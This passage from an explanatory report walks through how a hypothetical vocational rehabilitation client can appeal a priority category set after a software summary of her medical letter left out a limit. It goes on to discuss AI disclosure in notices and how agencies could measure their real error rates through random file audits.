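| Mediation | An impartial mediator helps both sides to reach a written agreement. It is voluntary, and the state pays the mediator. | Day 60, unless both sides agree to more time |
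| Hearing | An impartial officer hears evidence and witnesses. | Day 60, unless both sides agree to more time |
| Hearing decision | The officer sends both sides a written report within 30 days of the end of the hearing. | Day 90 |
| State review, where available | Either side requests it within 20 days after the decision goes in the post, and the reviewer decides within 30 days of the request. | Day 140 |
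| Court | Either side can sue in a state or federal court. | No time limit in the vocational rehabilitation rules |

The dates are based on a one-day hearing and the maximum time the rules allow for each step. A state may also set a deadline for requesting mediation or a hearing, and must tell Ruth if it does.

Mediation could settle the matter quickly if the counsellor reads the neurologist's letter and sees what the summary left out. But the discussions are confidential, so if the counsellor admits in mediation that she never opened the letter, Ruth can't use this at a later hearing and should bring the letter there instead.

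At the hearing, Ruth can present the letter, a diary of her bad days and a witness who has seen her during a relapse. She can question the counsellor and examine the relevant sources of evidence, which should include the summary. This leaves her much better placed than participants in Idaho's old budget appeals, who could not use the test booklet behind their scores. The hearing officer can't have been involved in her case before or have a personal or financial interest in it. Most public employees can't serve as hearing officers, but administrative law judges and university staff can.

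The officer can order the agency to put Ruth in category 1. He applies the federal law and regulations, along with the state's plan and any state policies consistent with them. If a score had moved her down the list because of her age, she wouldn't need to prove that the model was inaccurate, because using her age would break the rules. But the order would cover only her services, so other people with misleading summaries would stay in the wrong category unless the agency looked for them.

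The state review is less independent than the hearing because the reviewer is either the head of the state agency that includes the vocational rehabilitation unit or an official from the governor's office. To compensate, the law allows the reviewer to overturn a part of the hearing decision that favours the client only if clear and convincing evidence shows that it plainly conflicts with federal law, the state's plan or valid state rules.

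In court, either side can ask the judge to hear new evidence, and the judge decides whose case is more probable, which is the ordinary civil standard. While the case is pending, both sides must follow the final decision being challenged. The agency therefore can't keep Ruth in category 2 simply by suing, but if she loses the hearing and sues, she stays there during the case.

### Why an appeal protects a plan but not an applicant

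The agency generally can't suspend, reduce or end services it is already providing, including assessments and work on a plan, while a dispute is in informal resolution, mediation, a hearing or a state review. The only exceptions are when the client asks for the change or the agency has evidence that she or her representative obtained the services by fraud, misrepresentation or other criminal conduct.

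Suppose Ruth already has a job and a plan that includes a monthly meeting with a job coach. A program marks her as stable, and the agency proposes to stop the meetings. If she appeals, the meetings continue until the appeal is decided, so an error means the agency provides a few more meetings.

Ruth is on the waiting list, so she has no coach, course or advice on fatigue for the agency to continue during her appeal. The appeal can last 90 days or more, and she gets no help in that time, even if she later wins. Winning should still be worthwhile. Oregon orders each category by application date, so she should join category 1 at the place set by the date she applied, not at the end of the list.

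A refused applicant is in the same position. A state can start services early under an interim decision that someone is eligible, but it must still make the final decision within 60 days of the application, so an interim decision can't keep services going while an applicant appeals a refusal.

When a state starts a waiting list under an order of selection, it must also continue all the needed services in a client's plan if the client began receiving them before the order took effect. Oregon and Utah promise that people with plans will keep receiving services without interruption.

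An agency should therefore be stricter with software that influences eligibility or priority than with software that suggests changes to existing plans. When one more limit would put a new applicant in a higher category, the agency could have a second counsellor check the original records. In Oregon, this would apply to people with two limits, such as Ruth, and people with none. Checking only these cases would take less time than checking every case.

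### Help from the Client Assistance Program

Few people could prepare an appeal alone while ill and out of work. The Client Assistance Program can explain the rules and help clients during mediation or a hearing. The agency must tell people about the program when they apply, when they develop a plan, and whenever the agency reduces or stops a service. It must also describe the program's services to anyone it finds ineligible.

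Clients may choose a lawyer or another advocate, but the state doesn't have to pay for one in mediation. Someone in Ruth's position may appeal only if she can get free help. An experienced adviser would also know to ask for the seven answers behind her category, which she might not think to do herself.

The programme's funding is uncertain in 2026 because the administration's budget request would leave states to pay for it from their main grant. If Congress agreed, advice for people contesting a decision would compete with training and job coaching for the same money. The state would also decide how much to spend on helping people challenge its own agency, and even a fair-minded director with a long waiting list would find it hard to make that a priority. Unless Congress also changed the rules on notices, agencies would still have to refer clients to the programme, even if it had few advisers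 left.

### Whether clients learn that AI was involved

Federal rules specify what an agency must tell clients about eligibility, priority categories, plans and appeals, but they do not require it to disclose the use of AI. An agency that relied on a score to refuse someone would have to include the score in the written reasons if it was part of the evidence, though it would not have to mention that a language model had summarised a neurologist's letter.

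Professional guidance asks for informed consent but doesn't cover every counsellor, and the federal letter of 2024 only encouraged good practice.

States can set their own rules, and if a client asks, the agency must identify which of its regulations and policies come from the state rather than from federal law. Ruth could use this right to find out whether her state requires agencies to disclose their use of AI, but the answer wouldn't show whether anyone had used AI in her case. To find that out, she would have to ask her counsellor or find the summary in her file.

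The right to examine evidence at a hearing is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. An agency could solve much of the problem by adding two sentences to the notice about Ruth's category:

> A computer program summarised your medical letters. We recorded serious limits in work tolerance and work skills, but not in mobility.

The second sentence would help her more than the first because it would let her see the mistake immediately, whether software or a counsellor had made it.

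### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

States must report each year how many mediations they held and how many ended in agreement. They must also report how many hearings and state reviews people requested, and what the disputes were about. The Department of Education includes these figures in its annual report to Congress.

States must report who won only for hearing decisions that a state official later reviewed. For the rest, they report just the number of decisions, so the required figures don't show how most hearings end. States also send the US Department of Education a copy of every final decision, and a researcher could read these to work out how often clients win. States don't have to report whether software contributed to a disputed decision, so the only evidence of a faulty tool might be a remark in one of those decisions.

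Even a complete count of wins and losses would be a poor measure of how often agencies make mistakes. In a hypothetical agency, staff assign 1,000 clients to categories in a year, placing 50 too low and 30 too high. The 30 placed too high have no reason to appeal. Of the 50 placed too low, only 20 realise something is wrong, because the notice doesn't list their answers. Eight of these complain. The counsellor corrects five cases informally, mediation settles two, and one goes to a hearing. The agency reports one hearing for 1,000 decisions, although it made 80 mistakes.

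A new tool could make the reported figures look better while making decisions worse, because fewer people may suspect a mistake if its summaries are fluent and its notices polite. An agency that starts listing the seven answers in its notices may receive more appeals because clients can now see its errors, so it would be unfair to judge the agency by that increase.

An agency could estimate its real error rate by picking 200 recent files at random and having experienced counsellors reassess the clients. The counsellors would interview each client and read the original records, without seeing the first category or any software summary. The agency could then count how many people it had placed in too low or too high a category, and compare files where counsellors had used the software with files where they had not. That comparison would be much more reliable if the software had been assigned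 at random. The agency should correct any wrong category it finds, without making the client appeal.
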